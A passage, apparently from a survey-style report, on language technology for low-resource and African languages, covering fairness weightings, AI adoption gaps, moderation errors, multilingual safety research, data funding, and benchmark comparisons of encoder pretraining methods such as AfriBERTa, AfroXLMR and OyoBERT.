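If the exponent τ is 1, each language counts in proportion to its number of speakers. If τ is 0, all languages count equally, because any number raised to the power of 0 is 1.

Suppose there are only three languages, with 90 million, 9 million and 1 million speakers, and a technology has a utility of 0.80 in the large language, 0.40 in the medium one and 0.10 in the small one. Weighted by speakers, *M* is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.09 × 0.40 + 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.757. Weighted by languages, it is (0.80 + 0.40 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.433. A funder can afford one of three projects, and the table shows how much each would add to *M*:

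| Project | Utility before and after | Gain by speakers (τ = 1) | Gain in between (τ = 0.5) | Gain by languages (τ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the large language | 0.80 to 0.85 | **0.045** | 0.035 | 0.017 |
| Improve the medium language | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.018 | **0.044** | 0.067 |
| Improve the small language | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.004 | 0.030 | **0.133** |

Weighting by speakers makes the large-language project worth about 11 times as much as the small-language one, while weighting by languages makes the small-language project worth eight times as much as the large-language one. The medium-language project is worth the most for any τ between about 0.32 and 0.60.

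The other standards also lead to different conclusions. The project in the large language widens the gap between that language and the small one from 0.70 to 0.75. A minimum standard of 0.5 rules that project out and leaves the other two tied, since each would bring one more language up to 0.5. More data can't settle which weighting is right, because the answer depends on whether we owe something to languages or only to the people who speak them.

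When Blasi and colleagues weighted languages by number of speakers, the top priorities were mostly large languages that technology already serves well, such as Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish. Emphasising languages over speakers favoured very small ones, such as Warlpiri and North Sami. Balancing the two moved Amharic, Yoruba, Bambara, Bengali and Thai up the list. African languages with tens of millions of speakers rank highest under this compromise because they have fewer speakers than Mandarin, and they get no credit for their size when every language counts the same.

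Blasi and colleagues used results published by 2021, so their scores are out of date, but they show how much the weighting can matter. The main question-answering tests covered 17 of the world's roughly 6,500 languages, and a language without a test counted as zero. Even perfect scores in all 17 would have given an *M* of about 0.003 with every language weighted equally.

The size of the economy associated with a language's speakers predicted the number of language technology papers about it better than the number of speakers did. Papers that covered more languages didn't get more citations, so academics had little career incentive to include more languages.

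The measure depends on some strong assumptions, most of which Blasi and colleagues acknowledge. It is linear in utility, so an improvement from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as one from 0.8 to 0.9, even though a translation system at 0.2 may still be useless and one at 0.9 may be good enough for a hospital. It also leaves out the other languages people speak. A Yoruba speaker who is fluent in English loses much less from bad Yoruba technology than one who isn't. Finally, it assumes that all speakers of a language get the same utility, but in one test of spoken questions, utility was about 10% lower for speakers of coastal Swahili in Tanzania than for speakers in Kenya.

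### Replies in the wrong language

The clearest case of unequal treatment is a model that doesn't answer in the user's language, as GPT-4o often didn't when Azime and colleagues prompted it in Fon, Oromo or Bambara. Their test measures only the language of the reply, so it doesn't distinguish between a refusal, an answer in English and a misunderstood prompt, and it would count a wrong answer in good Oromo as a success.

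When a model answers in English instead of the user's language, the reply may still be useful to an Oromo speaker who learned English at school. Most Fon speakers live in Benin, where the official language is French, so even those who can read a second language may not understand English. Fon speakers who read French can ask again in French and get a good answer, but those who never went to school can't. So the model's failure in Fon does the most harm to people who have the fewest other sources of information.

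### Fewer people use it

We might expect people to use language technology less where it works worse. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Microsoft's estimates of the share of working-age people who use AI in 147 countries and territories. In 2025 the share was 9.9% in countries whose main language is low-resource, up from 8.5% a year earlier, and 21.3% elsewhere, up from 17.2%.

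Most of that difference has other explanations, since countries with low-resource languages also tend to be poorer and have less electricity and internet access. After adjusting for these factors and for the age of the population, Misra and colleagues estimated that language lowered the share of people using AI by 2.1 percentage points, less than a fifth of the raw difference. About 10% of people in these countries use AI, so removing that effect would still raise the number of users by about a fifth.

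This estimate is shaky, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.8 points. Three other methods gave similar estimates, from 1.7 to 2.3 points, but two of their intervals just included zero. After weighting to make the two groups of countries comparable, the comparison group carried about as much information as 21 countries would.

The researchers also had to give each country a single main language, which works badly in Africa. They classed Benin, Cameroon and the Democratic Republic of the Congo as high-resource, presumably because of French, but classed Côte d'Ivoire as low-resource, although French is its official language too. Millions of people who speak Fon or Lingala at home therefore count as well served. This probably led the researchers to underestimate the effect of language, though it's hard to be sure with so few countries.

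They found no clear evidence that the effect changed between 2024 and 2025. More recent figures compare regions, not languages. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) put AI use in the first quarter of 2026 at 27.5% in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South. IT之家's *微软报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Microsoft's next update, gave 28.8% and 16.2% for the second quarter. The gap therefore grew from 12.1 points to 12.6. Microsoft attributes part of the recent growth in Asia to models that handle Asian languages better. That supports the idea that language limits AI use, but Asian countries differ from African ones in many other ways.

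### Moderation that fails in both directions

Social media companies use classifiers much like the sentiment classifiers described earlier to find posts that break their rules. A weak classifier misses more harmful posts and removes more harmless ones, so users of low-resource languages face both errors more often.

Suppose a company uses a classifier to remove threats from 10,000 posts in each of two languages, and 100 posts in each language are threats. In the high-resource language, the classifier finds 90% of the threats and wrongly flags 1% of the other posts, so it catches 90 threats and removes 99 harmless posts. In the low-resource language, it finds 50% of the threats and wrongly flags 5% of the other posts, so it catches 50 threats and removes 495 harmless posts. Making the classifier stricter or more lenient would reduce one kind of error but increase the other. To reduce both,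 the company needs a better classifier or more human moderators who know the language.

Better vocabulary alone wouldn't be enough because, as Yong and colleagues point out, whether a word is offensive can depend on the culture. A classifier that learned insults from translated English examples may miss a local slur, and may flag a word that nobody in the country finds insulting.

Three people are suing Meta, Facebook's owner, in Kenya over the harm such failures can do. One is the son of an Ethiopian professor whom gunmen killed in 2021 after Facebook posts targeted him. The claimants argue that Facebook's recommendation system spread hateful posts during Ethiopia's civil war and that Meta had too few moderators who understood the country's languages. Meta has contested the lawsuit, and in April 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that it could hear the case.

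### Safety training that starts in English

Developers also train generative models to decline requests that could lead to harm and to take care with sensitive subjects such as self-harm, but they do most of this training and testing in English. Some of this behaviour carries over to other languages, but less reliably to languages the model handles poorly. *Evaluating and Mitigating Linguistic Discrimination in Large Language Models* (2024) compared four models in 74 languages and found marked differences between languages in the safety and quality of the replies. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better. But speakers of the languages with the least reliable answers would still tend to have the least reliable safeguards as well.

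Researchers know little about how large the problem is, because they have mostly studied English. Yong and colleagues reviewed safety papers from the main language technology conferences and found 118 in 2024 that covered only English and 35 that covered any other language. Even large languages other than English got little attention.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review from August, found the same imbalance in tests, training methods and studies of attacks, even though it excluded papers that dealt only with English. It also excluded papers not written in English, so it may have missed some local work.

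Azime and colleagues warn that translating English safety tests works worst for the languages where it would help most. If a translation system handles Wolof badly, the translated test will be faulty, and a dangerous reply in Wolof may go unnoticed.

#### Which languages are ready for testing

They therefore asked which African languages researchers could now include in safety tests. They considered how much text each language has in FineWeb2, how well Gemini translates into it, how many people speak it, and whether any country where it is spoken has a national AI policy.

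| Class | Languages | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully ready | 15 | Hausa, Swahili, Amharic, Yoruba, Southern Sotho |
| Mostly ready | 10 | Xhosa, West Central Oromo, Twi, Tswana |
| Emerging | 33 | Wolof, Lingala, Fon, Bambara, Moroccan Arabic |
| Foundational support needed | All others | Tigre, Wolaytta |

A language rated "fully ready" is a good candidate for a safety test, but its speakers may still get poor service. Southern and Northern Sotho are both in this top class, yet GPT-4o often failed to answer Sotho prompts in Sotho.

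Some of the criteria are also crude. The bottom class includes every language missing from FLORES-200 except Nigerian Pidgin, no matter how much text or support it has. Twi is a variety of Akan, but the report's table puts Twi in the second class and Akan in the third because FLORES-200 lists them separately.

The policy criterion is probably the weakest. Only 12 of Africa's 54 countries had a national AI policy, but 41 of the 57 African languages in FLORES-200 have speakers in at least one of them, so the criterion does little to distinguish languages. A policy also may not mean much to the people it covers, since most respondents to Azime and colleagues' questionnaire didn't know whether their country had an AI strategy.

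### The risks of being included

Including more languages would reduce most of these harms, but it would also make their speakers easier to monitor. A government that can't read millions of Hausa posts by hand could use a sentiment classifier to find the ones that criticise it. In AfriSenti's ethics statement, Muhammad and colleagues warn that those in power could use sentiment analysis to suppress dissent. They forbid commercial or state use of the tweets without their approval, and say that nobody should use a classifier trained on the data for high-stakes decisions about individuals, because it is unreliable on single texts.

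It's not clear how much protection the licence gives. A state that wants to track its critics is unlikely to be put off by it, and can collect and label tweets itself. Meanwhile, a small Nigerian company that wants to sort customer complaints has to ask for permission.

Speakers are safer in one way if their language stays low-resource, because poor tools make mass monitoring more expensive. But a government may use a poor classifier anyway, and it will then accuse more of the wrong people. The speakers would also go without better translation, search and health information.

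The other worry is that outsiders will take a community's data and keep the benefits. The linguist Steven Bird argued in 2020 that technologists who treat Indigenous languages as data they are free to take repeat a colonial pattern, and that communities should have authority over the work. As one alternative, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built speech recognition from recordings that Māori speakers donated. Its licence lets others use the data only in ways that benefit Māori. Azime and colleagues similarly recommend that African communities take charge of collecting and checking text in their own languages.

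Such control can keep out a company that would have built a useful product, and it can stop researchers from combining small datasets into one large enough for pretraining. It is also much harder to decide who should speak for Hausa speakers, who live in several countries, than who should speak for a small community.

### Who is paying for African language data

In 2026, funders mostly chose openness. LINGUA Africa is a grant programme from the Masakhane African Languages Hub, Microsoft, the Gates Foundation and Google.org, Google's charity. According to Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026), the programme received more than 800 applications from 64 countries and chose 26. Of all the applications, 85% came from Africa. Each project can get up to $250,000 in cash and, as iAfrica reported, up to $400,000 in computing credits.

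Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* lists 26 winners, 21 of them based in Africa, whose projects cover more than 50 languages, dialects and sign languages. The choice of languages seems to balance reaching many speakers against covering many languages. Swahili appears in five projects and Hausa in four, but others cover Awngi in Ethiopia and Tjwao and Doma in southern Africa, which have far fewer speakers. Many projects collect speech, which suits languages that people mainly speak rather than write.

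Ten of the 26 project titles mention health or medicine. These projects could bring some of the largest benefits, such as health advice that a mother in rural Uganda can understand, but recordings of patients are also among the most sensitive data. Anyone can use open datasets, including Microsoft and Google, which fund the grants and also sell AI models. Speakers may get better products as a result, but the people who made the recordings will have little say in what companies build with them.

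The sums are also small. If every project received the maximum, the cash would total $6.5 million, or at most about $130,000 per language.

Other programmes go through governments. In July 2026, the mobile operators' association GSMA and the governments of Benin, Kenya, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo launched ATLAS Umoja AI, which aims to extend Nigeria's approach to building language models across the continent (Whitehead, 2026, *GSMA and Five African Governments Launch ATLAS Umoja AI*). It is unrelated to the *ATLAS* study of multilingual training. A month earlier, the World Bank and the Gates Foundation had started a project to bring Chichewa (also known as Nyanja), Malawi's main language, into AI models (Whitehead, 2026, *World Bank and Gates Foundation Launch Initiative to Bring Chichewa Into AI*). Five of the LINGUA Africa projects also include Chichewa, so some languages may get several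 programmes while others get none.

According to *Africa's AI challenge* (Barker, 2026), Togo has also asked its citizens for texts, recordings and translations to train models in the country's languages. This could produce everyday language that web crawls miss, but it also puts the state in charge of the data. A voice recording gives the government a sample of the speaker's voice as well as their language, so the project's fairness depends partly on whether contributors can limit what officials do with it.

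## How encoder models are pretrained for particular languages

Collecting more text in an African language should make classifiers better, mainly by improving the encoder they start from. *SIB-200* (Adelani, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed how little a general multilingual encoder helps without such text. Annotators sorted English sentences from FLORES-200 into seven topics, such as sports and health, and the researchers applied the labels to the translations in 204 other languages. They trained classifiers on 701 sentences in each language and tested them on 204.

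In English, the larger version of XLM-R reached an accuracy of 92.1%, compared with 59.9% for a small neural network without pretraining. In 34 languages of the Atlantic-Congo family, which includes Yoruba, Wolof and Zulu, XLM-R did slightly worse than the small network, averaging 57.9% against 61.3%. Only two of these languages, Swahili and Xhosa, were in XLM-R's training text.

### Learning by filling in blanks

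Nearly all the encoders in this section are pretrained with masked language modelling, the method BERT made popular, in which a model learns to fill in blanks in text. For example, if the tokenizer keeps each word whole, the Swahili sentence "Mtoto anakunywa maziwa kila asubuhi" ("The child drinks milk every morning") might become "Mtoto anakunywa [MASK] kila asubuhi", and the model would have to predict "maziwa" ("milk").

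1. The training program picks about 15% of the tokens at random, in this case *maziwa* ("milk"). It usually replaces them with a blank, but in BERT's recipe it swaps one in ten for a random token and leaves another one in ten unchanged.
2. The encoder computes a list of numbers for the blank from the tokens on both sides of it.
3. An output layer turns this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model might give *maji* ("water") 0.35, *maziwa* 0.25 and *chai* ("tea") 0.20, and share the rest among thousands of other tokens.
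4. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right token, −ln 0.25 = 1.39.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the penalty. If this raises the probability of *maziwa* to 0.5, the penalty falls to 0.69.

The loss for a batch of text is the average penalty over the hidden tokens:

$$L = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \ln p(x_i \mid \tilde{x})$$

Here *M* is the set of hidden positions, *x*<sub>i</sub> is the original token at position *i*, and *x̃* is the text with the hidden positions blanked out.

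The exercise teaches both meaning and grammar. Knowing that *-kunywa* means "drink" helps the model guess *maziwa* ("milk"). If the program hides *mtoto* ("child") instead, the prefix *a-* on the verb is a clue that the missing subject is a person or an animal. The program picks new blanks on each pass through the text, so even a small corpus provides many exercises.

### Starting from scratch with under a gigabyte

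Researchers used to assume that a model could only work well for a low-resource language if it also learned from high-resource ones. Ogueji, Zhu and Lin (2021), in *Small Data?*, tested this by pretraining AfriBERTa on 11 African languages alone. The corpus came from the BBC's African-language news sites and Common Crawl, and the researchers removed text in the wrong language by hand. It held 0.94 GB, or 108.8 million tokens by their count (their per-language figures add up to 117 million). XLM-R was pretrained on about 2,395 GB, of which 4.8 GB was in African languages.

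The researchers first compared different designs. At about 75 million parameters, a model with ten layers did slightly better than one with four. Increasing the vocabulary from 25,000 to 70,000 tokens raised named entity recognition scores by about 6 points in Amharic and 4 in Kinyarwanda, though it also added parameters. They trained the final model, which had a vocabulary of 70,000 tokens and 126 million parameters, on two GPUs.

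| | mBERT | XLM-R base | AfriBERTa large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 172 million | 270 million | 126 million |
| Names, average of ten languages | 71.6 | 79.2 | 79.1 |
| Names, average without Amharic | 79.5 | 80.1 | 79.7 |
| News topics, Hausa | 83.0 | 85.6 | 90.9 |
| News topics, Yoruba | 71.6 | 71.1 | 83.2 |

In named entity recognition, AfriBERTa matched XLM-R's overall F1 score after fine-tuning, although XLM-R is twice its size and had learned from more than 2,000 times as much text. AfriBERTa scored higher in Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba, which were in its corpus, and lower in Luo and Wolof, which were not. It also scored lower than XLM-R in Nigerian Pidgin, probably because XLM-R's English training text helps with Pidgin.

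AfriBERTa's clearest gains over XLM-R were in classifying news by topic, but its 12-point lead in Yoruba probably overstates how well it handles the language. The test consists of BBC Yoruba headlines, and the BBC was also the main source of AfriBERTa's pretraining text. In Hausa, where the headlines came from another broadcaster, Voice of America, AfriBERTa led by 5 points even though it was pretrained on only half as much Hausa text as XLM-R.

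*AfroLM* (2022) describes a model for 23 African languages, also trained from scratch. It reports that the model outperformed AfriBERTa, mBERT and XLM-R base with a fourteenth of the data, and performed nearly as well as the adapted model described next.

### Adapting a multilingual model

A developer can also take an existing multilingual model and continue pretraining it with masked language modelling on text in the target language. Researchers call this language adaptive fine-tuning (LAFT), although it uses no labels. Its drawback is that each language needs its own copy of the model, so a service in 13 languages has to store 13 copies of XLM-R.

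Alabi, Adelani and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting Pre-trained Language Models to African Languages via Multilingual Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, adapted XLM-R to many languages at once, a method they call MAFT. They produced AfroXLMR by training XLM-R for three passes over about 12 GB of text in 17 African languages and English, French and Arabic. The three high-resource languages made up over a third of the text. According to Adelani, including them improves transfer from them to the African languages. The African corpora ranged from 55 MB of Nigerian Pidgin to 1.3 GB of Amharic.

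| | Names, 13 languages | News topics, 11 languages |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-R base | 79.2 | 74.6 |
| XLM-R base with MAFT (AfroXLMR-base) | 81.8 | 78.2 |
| XLM-R base with LAFT, one copy per language | 82.3 | 78.4 |
| XLM-R large | 80.8 | 76.7 |
| XLM-R large with MAFT (AfroXLMR-large) | 83.4 | not tested |
| XLM-R large with LAFT, one copy per language | 83.2 | not tested |

One shared model was almost as good as a separate model for each language, and the larger version was slightly better. The shared model also improved in languages outside its adaptation corpus. AfroXLMR-large scored 78.1 in Luo, up from 73.6 for XLM-R large, though its adaptation corpus contained no Luo text. A copy of XLM-R large adapted to Luo scored 78.2.

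These averages include English, so they understate the gain in African languages. With AfroXLMR-base, the African languages gained an average of 2.8 points in recognizing names and 4.0 in classifying topics, while English gained 0.5 in both. The difference between English and African-language scores therefore shrank by 2 to 4 points, but the remaining difference doesn't measure the language gap because the tests differ between languages.

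The gains varied widely by language. In news topic classification, AfroXLMR-base gained 10.5 points in Malagasy, 9.6 in Zulu and 9.1 in Yoruba, but less than 1 in Amharic, Somali and Swahili. The pretraining corpus and the test shared a source in Zulu (the newspaper *Isolezwe*) and in Yoruba (the BBC). The model may therefore have trained on articles it later had to classify, though it could not have memorised the answers because the corpus had no topic labels. The Somali corpus and test also shared a source, VOA, yet the score rose by only 0.3 points.

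MAFT barely changed AfriBERTa's average scores, which went from 76.8 to 76.2 for recognizing names and from 76.8 to 77.3 for classifying topics. Alabi and colleagues suspect that AfriBERTa's tokenizer covers too few languages. This suggests that it is better to add languages to a model with broad earlier pretraining, as in the comparison of monolingual and multilingual pretraining in the section on shared models.

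Adelani and colleagues later extended AfroXLMR to 61 African languages with at least 10 MB of text each. For languages with less, they used a translation model to produce more text, and then trained a version that covers 76 languages. In languages that earlier versions didn't cover, accuracy at classifying topics rose by up to 5 points on average. This method can work for a language with almost no text if it has a passable translation system, but few such languages have a good one, and the model learns from the translation system's mistakes.

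### Covering 517 languages

*SERENGETI* (Adebara, Elmadany and colleagues, 2022) covers many more languages. The researchers gathered 42 GB of text in 517 African languages and language varieties and in what they counted as the world's ten most spoken languages. The text includes news, government and health documents, and religious texts. They used 80 graphics chips to train a model about the same size as XLM-R base, with 278 million parameters.

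They compared it with other encoders on 20 datasets. These are some of the results, all F1 scores averaged over three runs:

| | XLM-R base | mBERT | AfriBERTa | AfroXLMR-base | SERENGETI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, 19 languages | 87.2 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 88.7 | 88.9 |
| News topics, Amharic | 85.0 | 59.0 | 86.5 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| News topics, Hausa | 85.8 | 81.4 | 92.6 | 88.7 | 89.9 |
| News topics, Yoruba | 54.7 | 71.8 | 81.8 | 75.1 | 79.9 |
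| Question answering, Swahili | 82.8 | 83.4 | 57.3 | 79.9 | 80.0 |
| Average of all 20 datasets | 76.9 | 77.9 | 80.4 | 81.1 | 82.4 |

SERENGETI has the best average, but it leads AfroXLMR by only 1.4 points. Its 2-point lead over AfriBERTa shrinks to 1 point (82.6 to 81.6) without the Swahili question-answering test, even though SERENGETI was pretrained on 45 times as much text. The two general multilingual models did best on the Swahili test.

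The datasets cover only about 30 of SERENGETI's 517 languages, so they don't show whether it is useful in most of the others. Only the language identification test includes all 517. SERENGETI has an F1 of 97.4 on it, but a model can recognise a language from its spelling without understanding it. Adebara and colleagues could check the pretraining text by hand in only 13 languages, because they lacked native speakers of the others. For many of the rest, the text is probably mostly religious, as it is in FineWeb2.

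Adding languages can worsen a model's results if the new text is too narrow. In the *SIB-200* tests, Glot-500, which covers about 500 languages, averaged 64.2%, compared with 71.0% for XLM-R base, which covers 100. Adelani and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variety in Glot-500's training text.

### One language only

A developer can also pretrain a model on one language alone. The main risk is that a low-resource language rarely has enough varied text. Azunre and colleagues trained a BERT model for Twi, a language of Ghana, in 2021 and warned that it favoured religious language because much of their text was religious. TwiBERT, another model for Twi, was trained largely on the Bible. Researchers have also built single-language models for Setswana (*PuoBERTa*, 2023) and isiXhosa (*BabyLMs for isiXhosa*, 2025). KinyaBERT, for Kinyarwanda, first runs each word through a program that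 separates its stem from its prefixes and endings, so it depends less on how an ordinary tokenizer splits words.

The most thorough comparison with multilingual models is for Yoruba. In *YoNER*, Falola, Alabi and colleagues (2026) collected 347 MB of Yoruba text from the web, Wikipedia and news sites and trained a small model, YoBERT, on it. They then machine-translated more than 1 GB of English text into Yoruba, which brought the corpus to 1.93 GB, and trained OyoBERT on all of it. Training took less than a day on one machine with Google's AI chips.

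| | Parameters | Sentence topics | News topics | Names | Parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfriBERTa | 126 million | 70.6 | 90.3 | 87.7 | 94.5 |
| AfroXLMR-large, 20 languages | 550 million | 74.8 | 94.0 | 89.3 | 95.0 |
| AfroXLMR-large, 76 languages | 550 million | 79.9 | 94.7 | 88.4 | 95.2 |
| YoBERT-base | 110 million | 69.2 | 92.1 | 85.0 | 94.0 |
| OyoBERT-base | 110 million | 80.5 | 94.0 | 86.7 | 94.4 |
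| OyoBERT-large | 337 million | 82.5 | 93.8 | 87.4 | 94.6 |

On the four tests in the table, OyoBERT-large ties with the 76-language AfroXLMR at an average of 89.6, a good result for a model with about 60% of the parameters. With two sentiment tests included, which the next section covers, OyoBERT-large has a higher average than any AfroXLMR model.

The machine-translated text mattered more than the focus on one language. YoBERT-base and OyoBERT-base have the same design and size and both cover only Yoruba, but OyoBERT was also trained on machine-translated text. This raised its score on classifying sentences by topic by 11.3 points, and its scores on the other three tests by less than 2 points each. The topic test, *SIB-200*, uses Yoruba sentences translated from English, so translated English text may be unusually good preparation for it.

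YoBERT also shows that a large corpus in one language isn't enough by itself. It was trained on about 13 times as much Yoruba text as AfriBERTa but was 2.7 points worse at finding names. AfriBERTa may have benefited from training on other languages, though the two models also differ in their tokenizers and training recipes.

#### From news to films and radio

Most African test sets come from the news, and a model's lead there may not carry over to other kinds of text. Falola and colleagues therefore had native speakers mark names in Yoruba sentences from the Bible, blogs, films, radio and Wikipedia. They fine-tuned OyoBERT-large and the 76-language AfroXLMR in three ways: on 6,877 news sentences, on 200 sentences from the kind of text being tested, and on all five small sets together. The table gives the F1 scores, with OyoBERT first in each pair:

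| Tested on | Trained on news | Trained on the same kind of text | Trained on all five kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bible | 69.8 / 77.2 | 81.5 / 84.9 | 85.0 / 89.6 |
| Blogs | 54.3 / 59.1 | 7.8 / 5.7 | 71.5 / 76.1 |
| Films | 42.2 / 50.7 | 34.1 / 18.8 | 56.1 / 53.7 |
| Radio | 72.5 / 70.5 | 65.8 / 50.8 | 89.6 / 90.8 |
| Wikipedia | 74.1 / 77.9 | 43.1 / 50.3 | 76.4 / 79.6 |
| Average | 62.6 / 67.1 | 46.4 / 42.1 | 75.7 / 78.0 |

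The two models scored 87.8 and 88.0 on news. When trained only on news, both did far worse on everything else, though AfroXLMR's scores fell less. OyoBERT was ahead on average only with 200 labelled sentences, when both models did badly. The F1 scores of 7.8 and 5.7 on blogs, for example, are too low for the difference to matter much, because neither model is usable. When a developer has enough labels to build something that works, AfroXLMR is usually a little better.

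The same thing happened in English. With 1,000 training sentences per source, RoBERTa, an English-only encoder, averaged 42.8 and XLM-R averaged 28.0. When the sources were combined, XLM-R scored slightly higher, at 67.6 to RoBERTa's 66.3. Single-language models may need fewer labelled examples to start learning a task, whatever the language.

The strongest evidence for OyoBERT comes from film dialogue, where it scored highest with all five kinds of text combined. Film characters use everyday Yoruba and sometimes mix in English, and Falola and colleagues suggest that a single-language model handles culturally specific text better. However, the labels may explain part of the low scores on film dialogue, because annotators agreed much less on the exact boundaries of names in films than in the Bible or on the radio.

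### Choosing related languages

If a language has too little text to train its own model, adding text from related languages might help more than adding text from other languages. Ògúnrẹ̀mí, Jurafsky and Manning (2023) tested this in *Mini But Mighty* by training three models with AfriBERTa's design. They trained one on 364 MB of text from the whole Niger-Congo family, one on 260 MB from its Bantu branch (Zulu, Swahili, Lingala and others), and one on 107 MB from its Volta-Niger branch (Yoruba, Igbo, Fon, Edo and Urhobo). Each model took 57 to 75 hours to train.

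Small models pretrained on a single language family showed no significant difference overall from the original AfriBERTa, which was pretrained on up to nine times as much text. The Volta-Niger model scored 79.7 on Yoruba news topic classification, compared with AfriBERTa's 79.9. But in Hausa, which belongs to another family, it scored 71.8 and AfriBERTa 90.1.

To separate the choice of languages from the amount of text, Ògúnrẹ̀mí and colleagues also trained AfriBERTa on the same number of megabytes as each of their models, reducing all its languages in proportion:

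| Text | Names | Parts of speech | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 107 MB, all of AfriBERTa's languages | 79.6 | 79.3 | 76.7 |
| 107 MB, Volta-Niger languages | 82.5 | 80.4 | 78.2 |
| 260 MB, all of AfriBERTa's languages | 78.1 | 85.5 | 77.5 |
| 260 MB, Bantu languages | 79.5 | 86.6 | 79.2 |
| 364 MB, all of AfriBERTa's languages | 76.7 | 84.8 | 78.1 |
| 364 MB, Niger-Congo languages | 77.0 | 85.7 | 78.7 |

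The related languages did better in all nine comparisons, by 0.4 to 2.9 points. Each difference is small compared with the variation between runs, but all nine are unlikely to favor the related languages by chance.

The comparison between the Volta-Niger model and the reduced AfriBERTa doesn't prove that relatedness helps. The tests are in Volta-Niger languages, and the simplest explanation for the result is that the Volta-Niger model had far more text in them. Igbo and Yoruba make up about 7% of AfriBERTa's corpus, so the reduced version has only about 8 MB of them, while the Volta-Niger model has roughly 70 MB or more. A better experiment would keep the amount of Yoruba the same and change only the other languages, for example Igbo and Fon in one model and Hausa and Somali in another.

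The comparison with the full-size AfriBERTa comes closer to that experiment, since both models were trained on about the same amount of Yoruba. AfriBERTa's additional 800 MB or so of text, mostly in Hausa, Amharic, Somali and Swahili, made almost no difference to how well it classified Yoruba news by topic. A developer who only needs Yoruba could probably leave that text out.

### What else changes with the choice of languages

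Most of these comparisons change several things at once:

| Model | African languages | Pretraining text | Parameters | Where the text comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfriBERTa large | 11 | 0.94 GB | 126 million | BBC news, web pages |
| AfroXLMR-base | 17 | 12 GB, after XLM-R's 2,395 GB | 270 million | Web pages, news |
| SERENGETI | 517 | 42 GB | 278 million | Religious texts, news, official documents |
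| Volta-Niger model | 5 | 0.107 GB | 126 million | News, religious texts, translations |
| OyoBERT-large | 1 | 1.93 GB | 337 million | Mostly machine translations, also web pages and news |

If SERENGETI beats AfriBERTa, the cause could be the languages it was pretrained on, its larger corpus, its extra parameters or its larger vocabulary. A few experiments change only one or two of these factors, and they suggest that corpus size, parameter count and vocabulary size can each matter about as much as the choice of languages.

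XLM-R large covers the same languages as XLM-R base but has about twice as many parameters. It scored 1.6 points higher at recognizing names and 2.1 points higher at classifying news topics. Adaptation to African languages raised these scores by 2.6 and 3.6 points, so doubling the model's size gave more than half the gain of adaptation without any new training text.

**Training objective.** Adebara and colleagues also trained two models on SERENGETI's corpus to detect which tokens in a sentence a program had replaced. These models averaged 79.5 and 79.9, against 82.4 for SERENGETI, which was trained to predict masked tokens. The difference is about twice SERENGETI's lead over AfroXLMR.

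The kind of training text may matter. Alabi and colleagues trained adapters, which are small extra layers that teach a fixed model a new language. They used news text, while earlier researchers had mostly used Wikipedia. The news adapters scored 4.2 points higher on a test of finding names in news text, a larger gain than AfroXLMR got on names from adaptation. The amounts of training text also differed, but the result fits the large drop from news to films in the Yoruba experiments.

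To make AfroXLMR smaller, Alabi and colleagues cut its vocabulary from 250,000 tokens to about 70,000 before adaptation, which halved the number of parameters. The average score for recognizing names fell by only 1.1 points, but the Amharic score fell by 6, from 76.1 to 70.1, which is more than the 5.5 points Amharic had gained from adaptation. The smaller vocabulary had no match for 3,395 pieces of the Amharic test text.

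Comparing XLM-R with AfroXLMR gives the best evidence for the effect of language-specific pretraining on its own, because the two models have the same architecture, size and tokenizer. In African languages, AfroXLMR scores on average about 3 points higher at recognizing names and 4 points higher at classifying news topics, though some of that gain may come from news sources shared by the pretraining and test data.

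### How much of the gap closes in Yoruba

The *SIB-200* topic task uses the same sentences in every language, so Yoruba and English scores can be compared directly if the Yoruba scores from *YoNER* are also accuracies. English scores 92.1%, and Yoruba is 17.3 points lower with the 20-language AfroXLMR, 12.2 with the 76-language version and 9.6 with OyoBERT-large. OyoBERT-large therefore closes 45% of the gap left by the 20-language AfroXLMR.

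That is a large share, on a task where machine-translated text seems to help most. The starting model had already been adapted, so the gap would probably have been larger with XLM-R itself. The test has only 204 sentences, so the 2.6 points between the 76-language AfroXLMR and OyoBERT amount to about five sentences. The English score also comes from XLM-R, and an English-only model, comparable to OyoBERT for Yoruba, might score higher and widen the gap again.

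## What language-specific pretraining gains in sentiment classification

Tweets are a harder test than news for African-focused encoders, because these models were trained on very little text that resembles tweets. Pretraining on African languages still improves sentiment classification, usually by 1 to 4 points on average and by more than 10 in Kinyarwanda and Yoruba. Further pretraining on tweets can help about as much. Researchers have mostly tested English on different tweets, so it is harder to tell whether either kind of pretraining narrows the gap with English.

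### How people labelled AfriSenti

AfriSenti contains more than 110,000 tweets in Amharic, Tigrinya, Oromo, Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba, Twi, Kinyarwanda, Swahili, Xitsonga, Nigerian Pidgin, Mozambican Portuguese, and Algerian and Moroccan Arabic. Hausa has 22,155 tweets and Xitsonga has 1,264. Oromo and Tigrinya have so few that Muhammad and colleagues set none aside for training, so classifiers for these two languages have to be trained on tweets in other languages.

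For most languages, three native speakers labelled each tweet as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers used the majority label and dropped tweets on which all three disagreed. For the three Ethiopian languages (Amharic, Tigrinya and Oromo), two people labelled each tweet and a more experienced third person chose the final label.

To measure how well the annotators agreed, Muhammad and colleagues used a kappa score, which corrects for the agreement that random labelling would produce:

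$$\kappa = \frac{P - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

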